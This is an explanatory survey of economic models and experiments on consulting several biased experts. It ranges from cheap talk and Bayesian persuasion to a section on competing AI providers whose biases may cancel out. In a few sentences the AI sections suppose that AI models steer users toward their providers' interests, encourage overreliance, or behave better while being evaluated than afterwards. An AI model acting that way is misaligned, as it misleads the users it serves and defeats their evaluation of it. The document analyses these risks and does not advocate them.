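An engineer who wants an embankment replaced is deciding whether to pay for a test of it. The test is worth most to him if it would show that the embankment must be replaced. But then other people's evidence will probably move the minister toward replacement anyway, so the engineer loses less by skipping the test than he would if he were the only expert. As with the cost of showing a report, this is true whichever way the other expert leans. The minister may therefore do better to consult one biased expert than to add a second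 who leans the other way.

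## Do people in experiments behave as these models predict?

The models so far make the strong assumption that the minister interprets every combination of reports correctly and that her advisers know she will. Economists test this by giving people, mostly students, the roles of experts and decision-maker and paying them according to the resulting decision.

In experiments with a single expert, the broad predictions hold, in that experts convey part of what they know and convey less when they are more biased. But Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, note that in earlier experiments experts told the truth more often than equilibrium requires, and decision-makers believed them too readily. A second expert therefore has less room to help than Crawford and Sobel's model suggests.

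### Two issues at once

Vespa and Wilson tested Battaglini's result that two experts can reveal everything when the decision involves two issues. Their subjects were 249 students at New York University. In each round, a computer picked a random position on each of two circles, in whole degrees from 1 to 360. Two experts saw both positions, and each recommended a position on each circle to the decision-maker, who then chose one on each. Because a circle has no ends, no pair of recommendations could imply an impossible state, whereas some pairs could when budgets were limited.

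A student earned $20 in a round if the choice matched his or her own ideal, and $8 less for every 45 degrees between the two, down to a minimum of $5. Two randomly drawn rounds counted for payment. Each student played five rounds in each role, then five more as decision-maker using advice from other groups. Everyone knew the experts' biases, which were always about 60 degrees in size and at right angles to each other, though their directions differed between sessions.

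| One expert's bias on each circle | The other expert's bias | Share of possible improvement achieved | Decision-maker's average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° and 60° | 60° and 0° | 77% | $15.19 |
| −30° and 50° | 50° and 30° | 56% | $11.12 |
| −45° and 45° | 45° and 45° | 39% | $9.28 |

In the third column, zero means the decision was no closer to the right one than it would be without information, and 100 percent means it was exactly right. Full revelation is an equilibrium in all three rows. When each expert was biased on only one circle, the decision-maker just had to follow the expert who was unbiased on each circle. In that case, students found the exact state, out of 129,600 possibilities, in 58 of 240 choices. With the other two pairs of biases, they found it once in 665 choices.

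The experts behaved similarly in every session. They usually recommended something near their own ideal, so they exaggerated roughly in the direction of their bias. Full revelation is still possible, because a decision-maker who knows the direction of each exaggeration can work out its size.

Suppose the experts have the biases in the last row and the right positions are 100° and 200°. The first expert exaggerates by 30° on each circle and recommends 70° and 230°. The second exaggerates by 60° and recommends 160° and 260°. On the first circle they exaggerate in opposite directions, so the 90° between their recommendations is the sum of their exaggerations. On the second they exaggerate in the same direction, so the 30° between their recommendations is the difference. Two numbers with a sum of 90 and a difference of 30 must be 60 and 30, and removing these exaggerations from the recommendations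 gives 100° and 200°.

When the experts had opposing biases, most students instead averaged the recommendations, usually giving more weight to the less biased expert if there was one. When both experts were biased in the same direction, most students took the less exaggerated recommendation and subtracted a fixed amount, often the expert's bias. In the example, these rules give 115° and 185°. Each rule is reasonable for a single issue, but Vespa and Wilson found no sign that students used what they saw on one circle to interpret the other.

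The experts' exaggerations were also erratic, so even the right formula would have left some error. Vespa and Wilson calculate that, with the advice the students received, the formula would have achieved 72 percent of the possible improvement in the last row. The experts' inconsistency therefore accounts for 28 points of the shortfall and the decision-makers' use of the advice for another 33. Part of that 33 comes from the circles, since in 28 percent of the data the decision-maker averaged around the wrong side. Letting students play 15 final rounds as decision-maker instead of five made no substantial difference.

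Vespa and Wilson suggest framing a debate so that each expert is unbiased on one of the questions. Battaglini's two questions to the engineer and the builder do this. The students' behavior suggests that the minister should ask those questions and do the arithmetic on the answers. Asking each man for a complete budget and then allowing for his bias is much harder, even though the theory treats the two methods as equivalent.

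In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) used a much simpler problem with two issues, each of which had only two possible values. Two experts again conveyed more information than one did, and how much they conveyed depended on whether each shared the decision-maker's interests on one of the issues. The experts revealed significantly less when a lie could produce messages that together pointed to an impossible state. The experiment gives little reason to rely on the threat of a decision that both experts dislike.

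### Exaggeration on a single issue

Minozzi and Woon (2019) tested Krishna and Morgan's prediction that, when experts speak in turn, a second expert helps only if the two are biased in opposite directions. They varied the number of experts and the size and direction of their biases. Decision-makers did no better with two experts than with one, whether the two were biased in the same direction or in opposite directions.

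Contrary to the prediction, decision-makers learned about the same amount in every version of the experiment, and more than theory predicts. The experts simply exaggerated, and the decision-makers recognised this and corrected for it. If the minister can already correct a lone adviser's figure fairly well, an opposing adviser has less to add. The results also suggest that the decision-makers used something much simpler than Krishna and Morgan's rule of ignoring self-serving replies.

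Exaggeration is harder to correct for without knowing which way an expert leans. In an earlier experiment by Minozzi and Woon (2016), two experts with private biases reported at the same time. They began by revealing more than they would in equilibrium, but they exaggerated more over the rounds and communication broke down. Even then, they exaggerated less skilfully than they could have, responding too little to their own private information and to their opponents' past behaviour. In a related experiment on lobbying, Minozzi and Woon found persistent exaggeration in both conditions by the last round. They conclude that competition crowds out people's reluctance to lie.

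Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter (2022), in *Trust Me*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which people suffer psychologically from lying and deceiving. In their experiment, this aversion made people better off, but competition between experts did not. Competing experts lied a great deal, and decision-makers did not realise how much.

These results make it risky to rely on the extra honesty seen in short experiments. Vespa and Wilson's experts, too, could have gained by exaggerating more, because the decision-makers were averaging their recommendations. If the experts had played long enough to discover this, the decision-makers might have learned less.

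Experts can also mislead by accident. In *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, Ballyk (2025) studied lone experts who shared the decision-maker's interests, but the decision-maker was wary of them. Most communicated poorly, and many spoke as they would to someone who trusted them, mainly because they did not think through how the decision-maker would react to each message. Prompting them to do so reduced the mistake. In Krishna and Morgan's model, the first expert has to think further ahead, since he must also foresee what the second expert will say.

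The dispute about Congress also depended on what people can be expected to foresee. Battaglini and colleagues had students play both committee members and the legislature, and found that larger biases reduced the information conveyed, as in Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium but not in Krishna and Morgan's. Biased members still improved the legislature's decisions. When biases were less extreme, the open rule's benefit of keeping policy from leaning towards the proposer outweighed any information gained under the closed rule.

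### When listeners do not know which expert is on their side

In most of the cheap-talk models, the minister knows which way each expert leans. The students in *Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) did not know this about their advisers. They answered multiple-choice maths problems with two possible answers, earning 50 cents for each correct choice and losing 50 cents for each wrong one. Two other students saw the correct answer and advised them. One adviser earned 50 cents for every student who chose correctly and lost 50 cents for every student who did not, and the other's pay was the reverse. Only the advisers knew which was which. The study involved 324 students, including a control group that worked without advice.

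In theory, the advice is worthless. If the experts disagree, students cannot tell who is lying, and if they agree, the hostile expert should have a reason for agreeing. On average, students who heard the two experts did not do significantly better than the control group. They did better when both experts told the truth, apparently because they believed any answer that both gave. This worked well because it was rare for both experts to give false answers. Boudreau and McCubbins count this result as a success for competition, but it depended on hostile experts choosing to tell the truth when they stood to gain from lying.

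Penalties for lying had a much clearer effect. A fine of $15 removed any reason to lie, since a hostile expert could typically gain only $5.50 from misleading the whole group. It made experts 44 percent more likely to tell the truth and students 56 percent more likely to choose correctly. A fine of $1 also worked, although lying could still be profitable. Boudreau and McCubbins found no significant difference between the two fines, but their estimates are too imprecise to show that the fines were equally effective.

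In other sessions, the experimenters checked the experts' answers half the time and silently replaced any false ones. Checking alone did not make experts significantly more honest, but checking combined with a $1 or $2 penalty for those caught lying did. The students benefited in both cases because they received fewer false answers.

Boudreau and McCubbins also let the experts argue. Each expert could give up to three reasons for an answer and reply to the other's reasons. The students then read the transcript, as human judges do in some experiments with debating AI systems. The friendly expert always told the truth and the hostile one always lied, so the two always disagreed. The students still chose better than the control group and than students who had heard two experts give answers without reasons.

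The arguments helped even though they made nobody more honest. A likely explanation is that students can at least partly check a reason for a maths answer, which makes it somewhat like hard evidence. Boudreau and McCubbins had predicted that reasons would make no difference, but they allowed for this exception. The result may not carry over to questions where a false reason is as hard to check as a false answer.

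### Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker, Olga Vyborna and Libor Dusek compared two ways of running a trial. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled how the facts came out, and a referee only listened and decided. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry, and the parties were witnesses with an interest in the outcome. One party deserved to lose and knew a hidden fact that would discredit his case.

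When his opponent knew nothing about the hidden fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often and led to better decisions, but when the opponent had a clue to it, the adversarial procedure did better on both counts. This agrees with Milgrom and Roberts's condition that somebody who would gain from correcting a mistake must have the means to do it. The experiment also shows that a clue can be enough when the opponent is free to pursue it.

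*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) used the same data to examine how referees decided when the deciding fact stayed hidden. Shin's case for adversarial procedure requires the decision-maker to count silence against the better-informed party. The referees did not reason this way, and the inquisitorial ones decided more accurately in these cases. Adversarial referees were more inclined to split the money at stake equally between the parties.

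This failure would remove the advantage in the embankment example that illustrates Shin's argument. If the minister tossed a coin whenever neither man had proof, instead of ruling against the engineer, she would be wrong as often as with the neutral investigator.

The parties themselves may behave more as theory predicts than the people who judge them. In *Information Gatekeepers*, two adversaries paid to gather evidence, and only 15 percent of their choices were mistakes, more often from gathering too much than too little. Each gathered more when his own costs were low or his opponent's were high. The response to the opponent's costs fits the models of Kartik and colleagues, in which evidence from one party makes further evidence less valuable to the other. Deciding whether another piece of evidence is worth its price is simpler than working out what an opponent's silence means.

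### Students and professional experts

An experimenter knows the state, so she can tell who lied and measure how far each decision was from the right one. This lets her separate the experts' failures from the decision-maker's. That is very hard to do with real committees or courts, because people often never learn which flood budget or verdict was correct.

They do this by removing much of what surrounds real advice. According to *Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, most experiments restrict experts to messages that state a value of the hidden information, usually a number. A professional also explains how he reached his figure, and results from the maths problems suggest that explanations can help even when the speakers are no more honest. Boudreau and McCubbins also changed experts after every problem so that nobody could build a reputation. A professional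 who expects to testify again has something to lose if he is caught lying, and even a $1 fine changed how students behaved.

Experience may make things worse, as practice did in Minozzi and Woon's experiments. Professional lobbyists and expert witnesses have had far more than a few dozen rounds to learn that exaggerating helps them. It is less clear whether experienced decision-makers would make the students' mistakes. A judge may have learned what a party's silence usually means, but she seldom finds out whether she interpreted it correctly.

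*Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) offers a partial check against real decisions, using roll-call votes in the US House of Representatives. Bills from biased sponsors tended to go to committees with a similar bias, and bills from unbiased sponsors to roughly unbiased committees. The House was also less likely to use a closed rule when the sponsor was more biased. Both patterns agree with informational theories, so professionals may arrive at sensible procedures even if students don't find the equilibrium in a short experiment. But roll calls record only how members voted, not what the committees knew or whether they reported it honestly.

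## Does competition work when each expert's way of answering is fixed in advance?

In most of the models so far, an expert learns the facts and then decides what to say. Under commitment, or Bayesian persuasion, he has to choose how he will answer before he learns the facts. A laboratory does this when it registers the design of a trial, as does a company when it releases a trained AI model.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an embankment needs replacing, and the minister will replace it if she thinks the chance is at least 50 percent. The engineer always wants it replaced. He can order any test, as long as he publishes the design and the result. An accurate test would get the embankment replaced 30 percent of the time. He does better with a test that fails every bad embankment and also fails a sound one three times in seven. The embankment then fails the test 60 percent of the time,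 and half of those times it is sound, so the minister is just willing to replace it. She knows how he has slanted the test and still can't do better than follow it. She is wrong 30 percent of the time, as she would be without any test.

### A second expert with a test of his own

Now suppose the official, who never wants the embankment replaced, can also order any test. If the two men's tests would lead the minister to replace the embankment without being certain that it is bad, the official gains from a further test that sometimes lowers her probability that it is bad below 50 percent. If the tests would lead her to leave it alone without being certain that it is sound, the engineer gains from a further test that sometimes raises that probability to 50 percent. Because one of the men gains from further testing whenever she would be left unsure, she learns the embankment's true condition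 in the only equilibrium.

A second engineer may not help at all. In one equilibrium, both engineers order the same slanted test, and neither gains by revealing more. In another, both order an accurate test because neither can take back what the other reveals, but both prefer the first equilibrium.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, prove more generally that adding experts never makes the set of equilibria less informative if every expert can order any test, including one coordinated with the others' tests. This holds even if each expert sees his result privately and can withhold it, provided he can prove it and the minister knows which tests the experts ran. However, experts with opposed interests do not always reveal the truth. If every percentage point of the minister's belief matters equally to both men, as in the model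 of Kartik and colleagues, neither expects to gain by adding a test, so there is also an equilibrium in which they reveal nothing.

### When competition reduces information

Real experts can't order every test. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that experts who collude still never reveal more than experts who compete, whatever each of them wants, as long as one condition holds. Whatever the others reveal, each expert must be able to bring about, on his own, any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. If the experts can also all order the same tests, adding an expert never reduces the information in the least informative equilibrium. If the condition fails, competition reveals less than collusion for some preferences.

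Their example has two companies, each with a drug that works for 20 percent of patients. Half of the patients buy whichever drug is more likely to work for them. The other half buy the better drug only if its chance of working is above 50 percent. Each company can publish a test that tells every patient whether its drug will work for them, or publish nothing. The table gives the share of patients who buy from each company.

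| | Company 2 publishes nothing | Company 2 publishes its test |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 publishes nothing | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| Company 1 publishes its test | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

A company that publishes alone wins every patient its drug can help. But it also tells the other 80 percent that its drug is useless to them, and the less demanding half of those patients buy from its rival. Each company therefore sells more by not publishing, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded, they would publish both tests.

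The condition fails here because neither company can test the other's drug. If they could, each would want to reveal which patients its rival's drug doesn't help, and full information would be an equilibrium. Even when the condition holds, competing experts may reveal different facts than colluding experts would, and a particular decision-maker may find the competing experts' facts less useful.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that tests are free, that the experts choose them at the same time, and that the decision-maker can take in everything they reveal. If experts take turns, one may keep quiet because he expects that anything he reveals will prompt others to reveal more than he would like. However, Wu and Ye (2021), in a paper also called *Competition in Persuasion*, report that in a laboratory experiment two competing senders who took turns revealed more in total than one sender did.

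### Choosing one of two experts

A minister may learn more by listening to fewer experts. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a policy is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Each of two experts has a small chance, say 10 percent, of being unbiased, and otherwise wants the policy adopted whatever its effects. Each commits to a reporting rule before he knows the facts or whether he is biased, and the minister sees both rules.

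If the decision maker listens to both experts, there is an equilibrium in which an unbiased expert tells the truth and a biased one always recommends adopting the policy. She adopts it unless either expert advises against it, and she is right 59.5 percent of the time.

If she instead compares the rules and then hears only one expert, she is right every time, in every equilibrium. An expert who follows the rule above stops a harmful policy only when he wants it stopped. If she hears his rival, the policy stops when the rival wants it stopped, which is usually when the first expert wants it adopted. Each therefore wants to be the one she hears, and can make sure of it by promising to tell the truth slightly more often than the other. They keep outdoing each other until both promise to tell the truth always. Each then gets the decision he wants only 55 percent of the time, so the power to commit,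 which helps a lone expert, hurts two who compete.

The result holds if an expert has any chance above zero of being unbiased, but it fails at zero. Both experts then want the same thing, neither cares which of them the decision maker hears, and both can recommend adoption every time. The result is also fragile in practice when the chance is small. If it is one in a thousand, an expert who follows the original rule gains only a tenth of a percentage point by being the one she hears, and real experts might not bother to compete for so little.

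### AI providers whose biases cancel out

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study competing AI companies in a setting of this kind. A user must choose an action without knowing the state, and the companies' AI models have information that she lacks. Each company commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its model replies given that information and the conversation so far. The user knows the rules, talks to the models and then acts. The companies care what she does and may want to steer her.

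Collina and colleagues don't assume that any provider shares the user's interests. They assume only that some mixture of the providers' interests comes close to hers. Let u(a, θ) be her utility, meaning how well action a suits her in state θ, and let U₁ to U_k be the utilities of the k providers. There must be weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

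|w₁U₁(a, θ) + … + w_kU_k(a, θ) + c − u(a, θ)| ≤ ε.

They call this approximate market alignment. The smaller ε is, the better the mixture fits. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

Their main example is a doctor who consults AI models that belong to two drug companies. Each patient needs one of two drugs, with equal probability. The doctor's utility is 1 if she prescribes the right drug and 0 if she doesn't. Each company also gets 1 when she prescribes the right drug, plus 2 whenever she prescribes its own, so both care more about sales than about cures. But she always prescribes one of the two drugs, so the sales bonuses average 1 whichever she chooses. Her utility is therefore exactly the average of the companies' utilities, minus 1, and ε is zero.

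If either company releases an honest model, the doctor always chooses correctly. Each company then gets 1 for the cure and makes the sale, worth 2, half the time, so it gets 2 on average. The companies' utilities always add up to 2 plus twice the doctor's, which is 4 when she is always right and less when she isn't. So if she ever does worse, at least one company is getting less than 2 and would gain by releasing an honest model. Suppose both models are uninformative and she always prescribes the first company's drug. The second company gets only 0.5, and would get 2 if it released an honest model.

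The doctor therefore does as well as possible in every equilibrium, whereas with cheap talk, full revelation was at best one of many equilibria.

### Three versions of the result

The general proof uses the same comparison. It assumes that the user is doing badly and takes a weighted sum of what each provider would gain by switching to the rule that is best for her. This sum can't be positive in equilibrium, yet it must be positive if her own gain would be large enough. The reasoning works only if a switch has the same result whichever provider makes it. Collina and colleagues prove three theorems that meet this requirement in different ways.

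In the first, the user consults every provider and makes perfect use of what she learns. The theorem assumes that a single provider who fully shared her interests could lead her to the best action given everything she and the providers know. She would then take that action whichever provider had switched. In every equilibrium, she gets at least what such a provider would give her, minus 2ε.

The second theorem assumes only that this ideal provider could teach her roughly how good each action is. A small difference in her estimates could now change which action she chooses, so it might matter who had switched. Collina and colleagues therefore assume that she chooses partly at random, with better actions more likely, so that a small change in her estimates only slightly changes how likely she is to choose each action. They also assume that she honestly reports her current estimates in every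 round of conversation. Finally, her information and the providers' must be substitutes, which means roughly that each is worth less to her once she has the other.

She then loses at most 2ε, plus an amount that shrinks as the conversation gets longer, plus another for the randomness of her choice. The constants in the formula are so large that, even with only two actions and ε equal to zero, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the conversation lasts about ten quadrillion rounds. Real conversations might do far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

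In the third theorem, the user evaluates all the models and then uses only the one that serves her best. She again loses at most 2ε compared with using a provider who fully shared her interests, and the theorem assumes only market alignment. If any provider switched to the best rule for her, she would use his model and learn only from it, so the result would be the same whoever switched. When she combines several models, how much an improvement in one helps her depends on what the others reveal, which is why the other two theorems need more assumptions. She gives up nothing by using a single model here, because all the providers have the same information.

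All three theorems require the providers to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer have utilities that add up to hers. If each designs his reports as if he were the only one she heard, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since she would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer arranges his reports so that she acquits all the innocent and half of the guilty. She then gets 5/3 on average instead of 2, which is no better than if she had convicted everyone.

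### What the experiments test

Collina and colleagues first tested whether a mixture of biased models can be closer to a user than any one of them. On 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, a language model with a fixed prompt stood in for the user, and the same model with 100 rewordings of that prompt stood in for the providers. The best weighted combination of providers had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single provider's.

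For films in the MovieLens dataset, the target was real viewers' average rating. The best combination reduced the error by about 75 percent, or 71 percent if the weights had to add up to 1. The simple average did worse than the best single provider, so biases don't cancel just because there are many of them. The third test used OpinionQA, which contains answers to survey questions from Americans and from nine language models. On each of four sets of questions, for 50 randomly chosen people, the best combination was again closer to their answers on average than any single model.

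These results are encouraging, but they measure average error, while ε depends on the largest error. If a combination matches the user on 19 actions out of 20 and is off by 1 on the last, its mean squared error is only 0.05. But adding a constant to the combination cannot bring ε below 0.5, so the guarantee of losing at most 2ε rules out nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. In the ETHICS test, the user and all the providers were also the same underlying model, so the test could not detect any bias that the model has under every prompt.

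Collina and colleagues also simulated competition for a user who picks one provider. They calculated the equilibria for small tables of utilities, one based on film ratings, with up to five or six providers. The user always got at least what the theory guarantees, and in most cases more. Adding a second provider usually helped her considerably. But the simulations included no conversations with AI models, and the user knew every provider's rule. They do not test whether real companies would behave this way.

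### Many users with different interests

A real provider serves many people, who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to this case, with each user again choosing one provider. The outcome then depends on whether a provider can commit to a different rule for each user or must offer everyone the same one, as with a model that anybody can download.

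Suppose two users need the same information. The first provider gains 1 if the first user finds the right answer, but 2 if the second user remains uninformed and plays safe. The second provider has the same payoffs with the users' roles swapped. If each provider must release a single public model, an honest model informs both users and earns its provider 1, while an uninformative model earns 2. Both providers therefore release uninformative models. If they can give each user a different model, the first provider informs the first user, the second informs the second, and both users learn the truth.

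Collina and colleagues prove that when providers can personalize, every user does nearly as well as she would with a provider who fully shared her interests. The result requires each provider's utility to be roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and a mixture of the parts that concern a given user to come close to her own utility. Adding users with unusual interests doesn't weaken the guarantee for existing users. The result is somewhat surprising, because a lone provider could use personalization to exploit each user separately.

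Public models require a stronger condition, that each provider's utility is roughly a weighted sum of the users' utilities. If this holds and providers can reveal everything they know, all users do well, but adding one user can undo this. In a test on OpinionQA that treated demographic groups as users, the errors were about 40 percent larger for the stronger condition than for the weaker one.

The extension also allows providers to have different information. Its guarantee then covers only information that all the providers in the mixture have, so a user may miss something that only one of them knows.

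### Shared biases, hidden rules and equilibrium play

The two drug companies' biases cancel only because the doctor always prescribes one drug or the other. Suppose some patients need no drug. Prescribing nothing gives neither company a sale, so the average of their utilities includes a bonus for prescribing something. No choice of weights brings ε below 1/2, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the doctor does well. The doctor still might, since each company would rather make a sale itself than lose it to the other.

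When experts fully share a bias, competition can fail completely. Two engineers who both want the embankment replaced can each offer the slanted test that gets it replaced 60 percent of the time. A more accurate test would win the minister's business but get the embankment replaced less often, so neither engineer offers one. AI companies may well share biases of this kind, since they might all gain, for instance, if users relied on AI more than was good for them.

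Collina and colleagues also suggest that market alignment could arise by chance if every provider tries to serve the user and their errors are independent, since many such errors would average out. But by their formula, with 10 actions and 100 possible states, it takes about 530 models to be 95 percent sure that the simple average of their utilities is within 0.1 of the user's for every combination of action and state. Only a handful of companies make leading models, and those models often make the same errors.

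The user must also know how each provider's model behaves. Collina and colleagues suggest that she can learn this from its past answers. Small mistakes in what she learns do little harm in the third theorem, because she only has to notice when a provider switches to a much better rule. But in the model of Gradwohl and colleagues, the experts outbid each other in tiny steps, and she has to notice every one. Systematic mistakes do more harm in both. If she can't check the answers and picks the model that sounds most convincing, providers will compete to sound convincing. A model might also behave better while she is evaluating it than afterwards.

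The theorems describe only equilibria, so they do not rule out harmful agreements between providers. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games, and that the user must draw the right conclusions from everything the models tell her. Vespa and Wilson's students failed to draw the right conclusions from just two experts, even though they knew the experts' biases. Commitment may also weaken as AI systems begin to remember users and adapt to them. Collina and colleagues expect that cheap-talk models may then describe these systems better.

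## How much does each further expert add when experts can be mistaken?

In most of the models so far, the experts know the truth, and a second one is useful because he changes what the first is willing to say. Real experts make mistakes. This gives the minister a simpler reason to consult several, since some of their errors will cancel out. How much she gains depends on whether they tend to make the same errors and whether they stay honest when she consults more of them.

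### Averaging honest reports

Suppose n honest experts each estimate the right flood budget. Each estimate has an error variance of s², and any two experts' errors have correlation r. The variance of the summed errors is made up of n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs², because every expert's error varies with every other's. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

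Adding experts shrinks only the second part. The table gives the variance of the average as a share of one expert's variance.

| Number of experts | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is r = 0.5, averaging more experts never brings the error variance below half of one expert's. Averaging two experts with independent errors achieves the same reduction. If one expert typically misses by €10 million, the average of a thousand experts with r = 0.5 still typically misses by about €7 million.

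### When another adviser makes the first less honest

Biased experts add a further difficulty. Suppose the right budget is proportional to the share of the river bank that is weak, from nothing if the whole bank is sound to €100 million if all of it is weak, and every share is equally likely. Each adviser has inspected one stretch, chosen at random, and tells the minister whether it was weak. If k of n honest advisers report a weak stretch, she should spend (k + 1)/(n + 2) of the €100 million.

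With one adviser, she spends €33.3 million if he reports a sound stretch and €66.7 million if he reports a weak one. An adviser who found a sound stretch can therefore raise the budget by €33.3 million by lying, but he prefers to lie only if his bias exceeds half that increase, or €16.7 million. With two honest advisers, each report moves the budget by only €25 million. A lie then overshoots the budget he wants by less, so an adviser stays honest only if his bias is at most €12.5 million.

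| Advisers, all honest | Largest bias that keeps them honest | Minister's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €16.7 million | 0.056 |
| 2 | €12.5 million | 0.042 |
| 3 | €10 million | 0.033 |
| 8 | €5 million | 0.017 |
| 18 | €2.5 million | 0.008 |

Suppose both advisers want €15 million too much. Either would be honest if the minister consulted only him. But if she gives equal weight to both, each will call his stretch weak whatever he found, and she learns nothing. Her loss is then 0.083, compared with 0.056 if she asks only one. She can avoid this by ignoring one adviser, but then he adds nothing, even though he inspected a part of the bank that nobody else has seen.

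The direction of the other adviser's bias makes no difference here. An official who wants €15 million too little has the same limit of €12.5 million. Opposing experts who both know the truth can expose each other's lies, but two men who inspected different stretches will often disagree honestly, so their disagreement doesn't show that either lied. *Interested Experts and Policy Advice* (Austen-Smith, 1993) studies two advisers with imperfect information of this kind. According to *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018), the 1993 paper found little difference between like and opposing biases, and found that advisers reveal more when they report in turn than simultaneously.

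### A loyal adviser or an independent one

A leader often has to choose between an adviser who shares her aims and one who knows things she doesn't. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) studies a leader who has some information of her own and can consult one or two advisers at a small cost. One adviser has views close to hers, but his information is imprecise or overlaps with what she already has. The other is more biased but has independent or more precise information.

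The inspections illustrate the choice. Suppose the minister has inspected one stretch herself. A loyal adviser wants exactly what she wants, but half the time he has inspected the same stretch. An engineer has always inspected a different stretch, but he wants to spend too much. The engineer doesn't know whether the loyal adviser has anything new to tell the minister.

| Engineer's bias | Whom she should consult | Her expected loss |
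|---|---|---|
| Up to €11.4 million | both | 0.038 |
| €11.4 million to €12.5 million | the engineer only | 0.042 |
| Above €12.5 million | the loyal adviser only | 0.049 |

As the engineer becomes more biased, the decision maker first dismisses the loyal adviser and later hires him back in the engineer's place. Park and Squintani find the same sequence in their model. The leader consults the better-informed adviser whenever he will be honest, because his information is more valuable, and adds the loyal one only if the better-informed one will still be honest. They conclude that a new leader whose views differ from her experienced advisers' should often keep those advisers and not mix them with inexperienced loyalists. In the inspection example, however, the decision maker should consult the engineer alone only for a narrow range of biases, and she would need to know the engineer's bias rather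 precisely to tell that it was in that range.

In Park and Squintani's main model, the leader delegates the decision only to the more loyal adviser, and only if he leans the same way as the better-informed one. His preferences then lie between the leader's and the better-informed adviser's, so he may be able to get honest advice from that adviser, who would mislead the leader.

### Many experts and a yes-or-no decision

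When many experts report on a yes-or-no decision, a single report usually doesn't change the outcome. An expert who cares about the outcome should therefore consider when his report would change it, and report as if he were in that situation.

Suppose six inspectors have each examined one section of an embankment. The minister wants to rebuild it if at least three sections are weak, but the inspectors want to rebuild it only if at least four are. An inspector who finds his section weak can prove it or keep quiet. If all the others are honest, his evidence matters only when exactly two of them have found weak sections. His would be the third, which would lead the minister to rebuild when he thinks she shouldn't, so he hides it. Wolinsky (1999), in *Eliciting Information From Multiple Experts*, shows that in a setting like this the decision-maker gets no useful information from experts who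 share a bias and cannot talk to each other.

The minister learns more if she lets the inspectors confer before they report. All six together will tell her when they have found four or more weak sections, because they too then want to rebuild. Less obviously, Wolinsky shows that she can learn even more by letting them confer only in smaller groups. Three inspectors who have each found a weak section may well recommend rebuilding, because the other three have probably found at least one more. If the others have found none, the minister still learns of the three weak sections, which the inspectors would have kept from her if all six had conferred.

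Adding more experts doesn't necessarily let the decision maker learn the truth. Kailin Chen (2025), in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, considers shareholders who hold an advisory vote on an acquisition, after which the manager decides. Each shareholder has a little information about whether profits will be high, middling or low. Everybody wants the deal if profits will be high and nobody does if they will be low, but only the manager wants it if they will be middling. If many shareholders voted according to their information, the tally would almost settle which level of profits to expect, and a single vote could change the decision only on the borderline between low and middling. Shareholders oppose the deal in both of those cases, so each would vote no regardless of his information. Chen proves that the manager cannot fully learn the truth even from an unlimited number of shareholders.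 Earlier work without the middling case had found that she could if the two sides' stakes were similar enough.

Battaglini (2004), in *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts*, is more optimistic. He also finds that noisy experts never reveal everything, because the decision-maker faces a trade-off between how truthful each expert is and how many experts' observations she can combine. To keep them truthful, she has to restrict what each reports on, as with the questions to the engineer and the builder, and so she gives up some of their observations. But the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of experts grows, even if their errors are large and their biases are substantial and similar.

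She can also do better if she can commit to a decision rule. In Chen's model, she can reach her best outcome by randomizing between two voting rules, one of which rewards honesty. Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite show in *Aggregation of Expert Opinions* that small departures from her preferred rule are enough to induce honest reports when the experts are very accurate or very numerous. A single expert then has little chance of changing the outcome by lying, so a small reward for honesty outweighs the expected gain from a lie.

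### Experts who protect their reputations

Some advisers care more about looking competent than about the decision. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in 2001 that such advisers may simply repeat what everybody already believes. Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov (2019) build on that work in *Independent versus Collective Expertise*.

Suppose the minister thinks there is a 60 percent chance that an embankment is sound, and an inspector's test gives the right answer 65 percent of the time. Nobody, including the inspector, knows whether he is good at his job, but the minister will eventually learn whether the embankment was sound and judge him by that. He therefore gives whichever answer is more likely to prove right. If his test indicates that the embankment is weak, the chance that it is weak rises to 55 percent, so he reports what he found. If the minister had initially thought there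 was a 70 percent chance that it was sound, the same result would raise the chance of weakness only to 44 percent, and he would report that it was sound. In general, he reports his result honestly only if the minister's initial confidence is no greater than the accuracy of his test.

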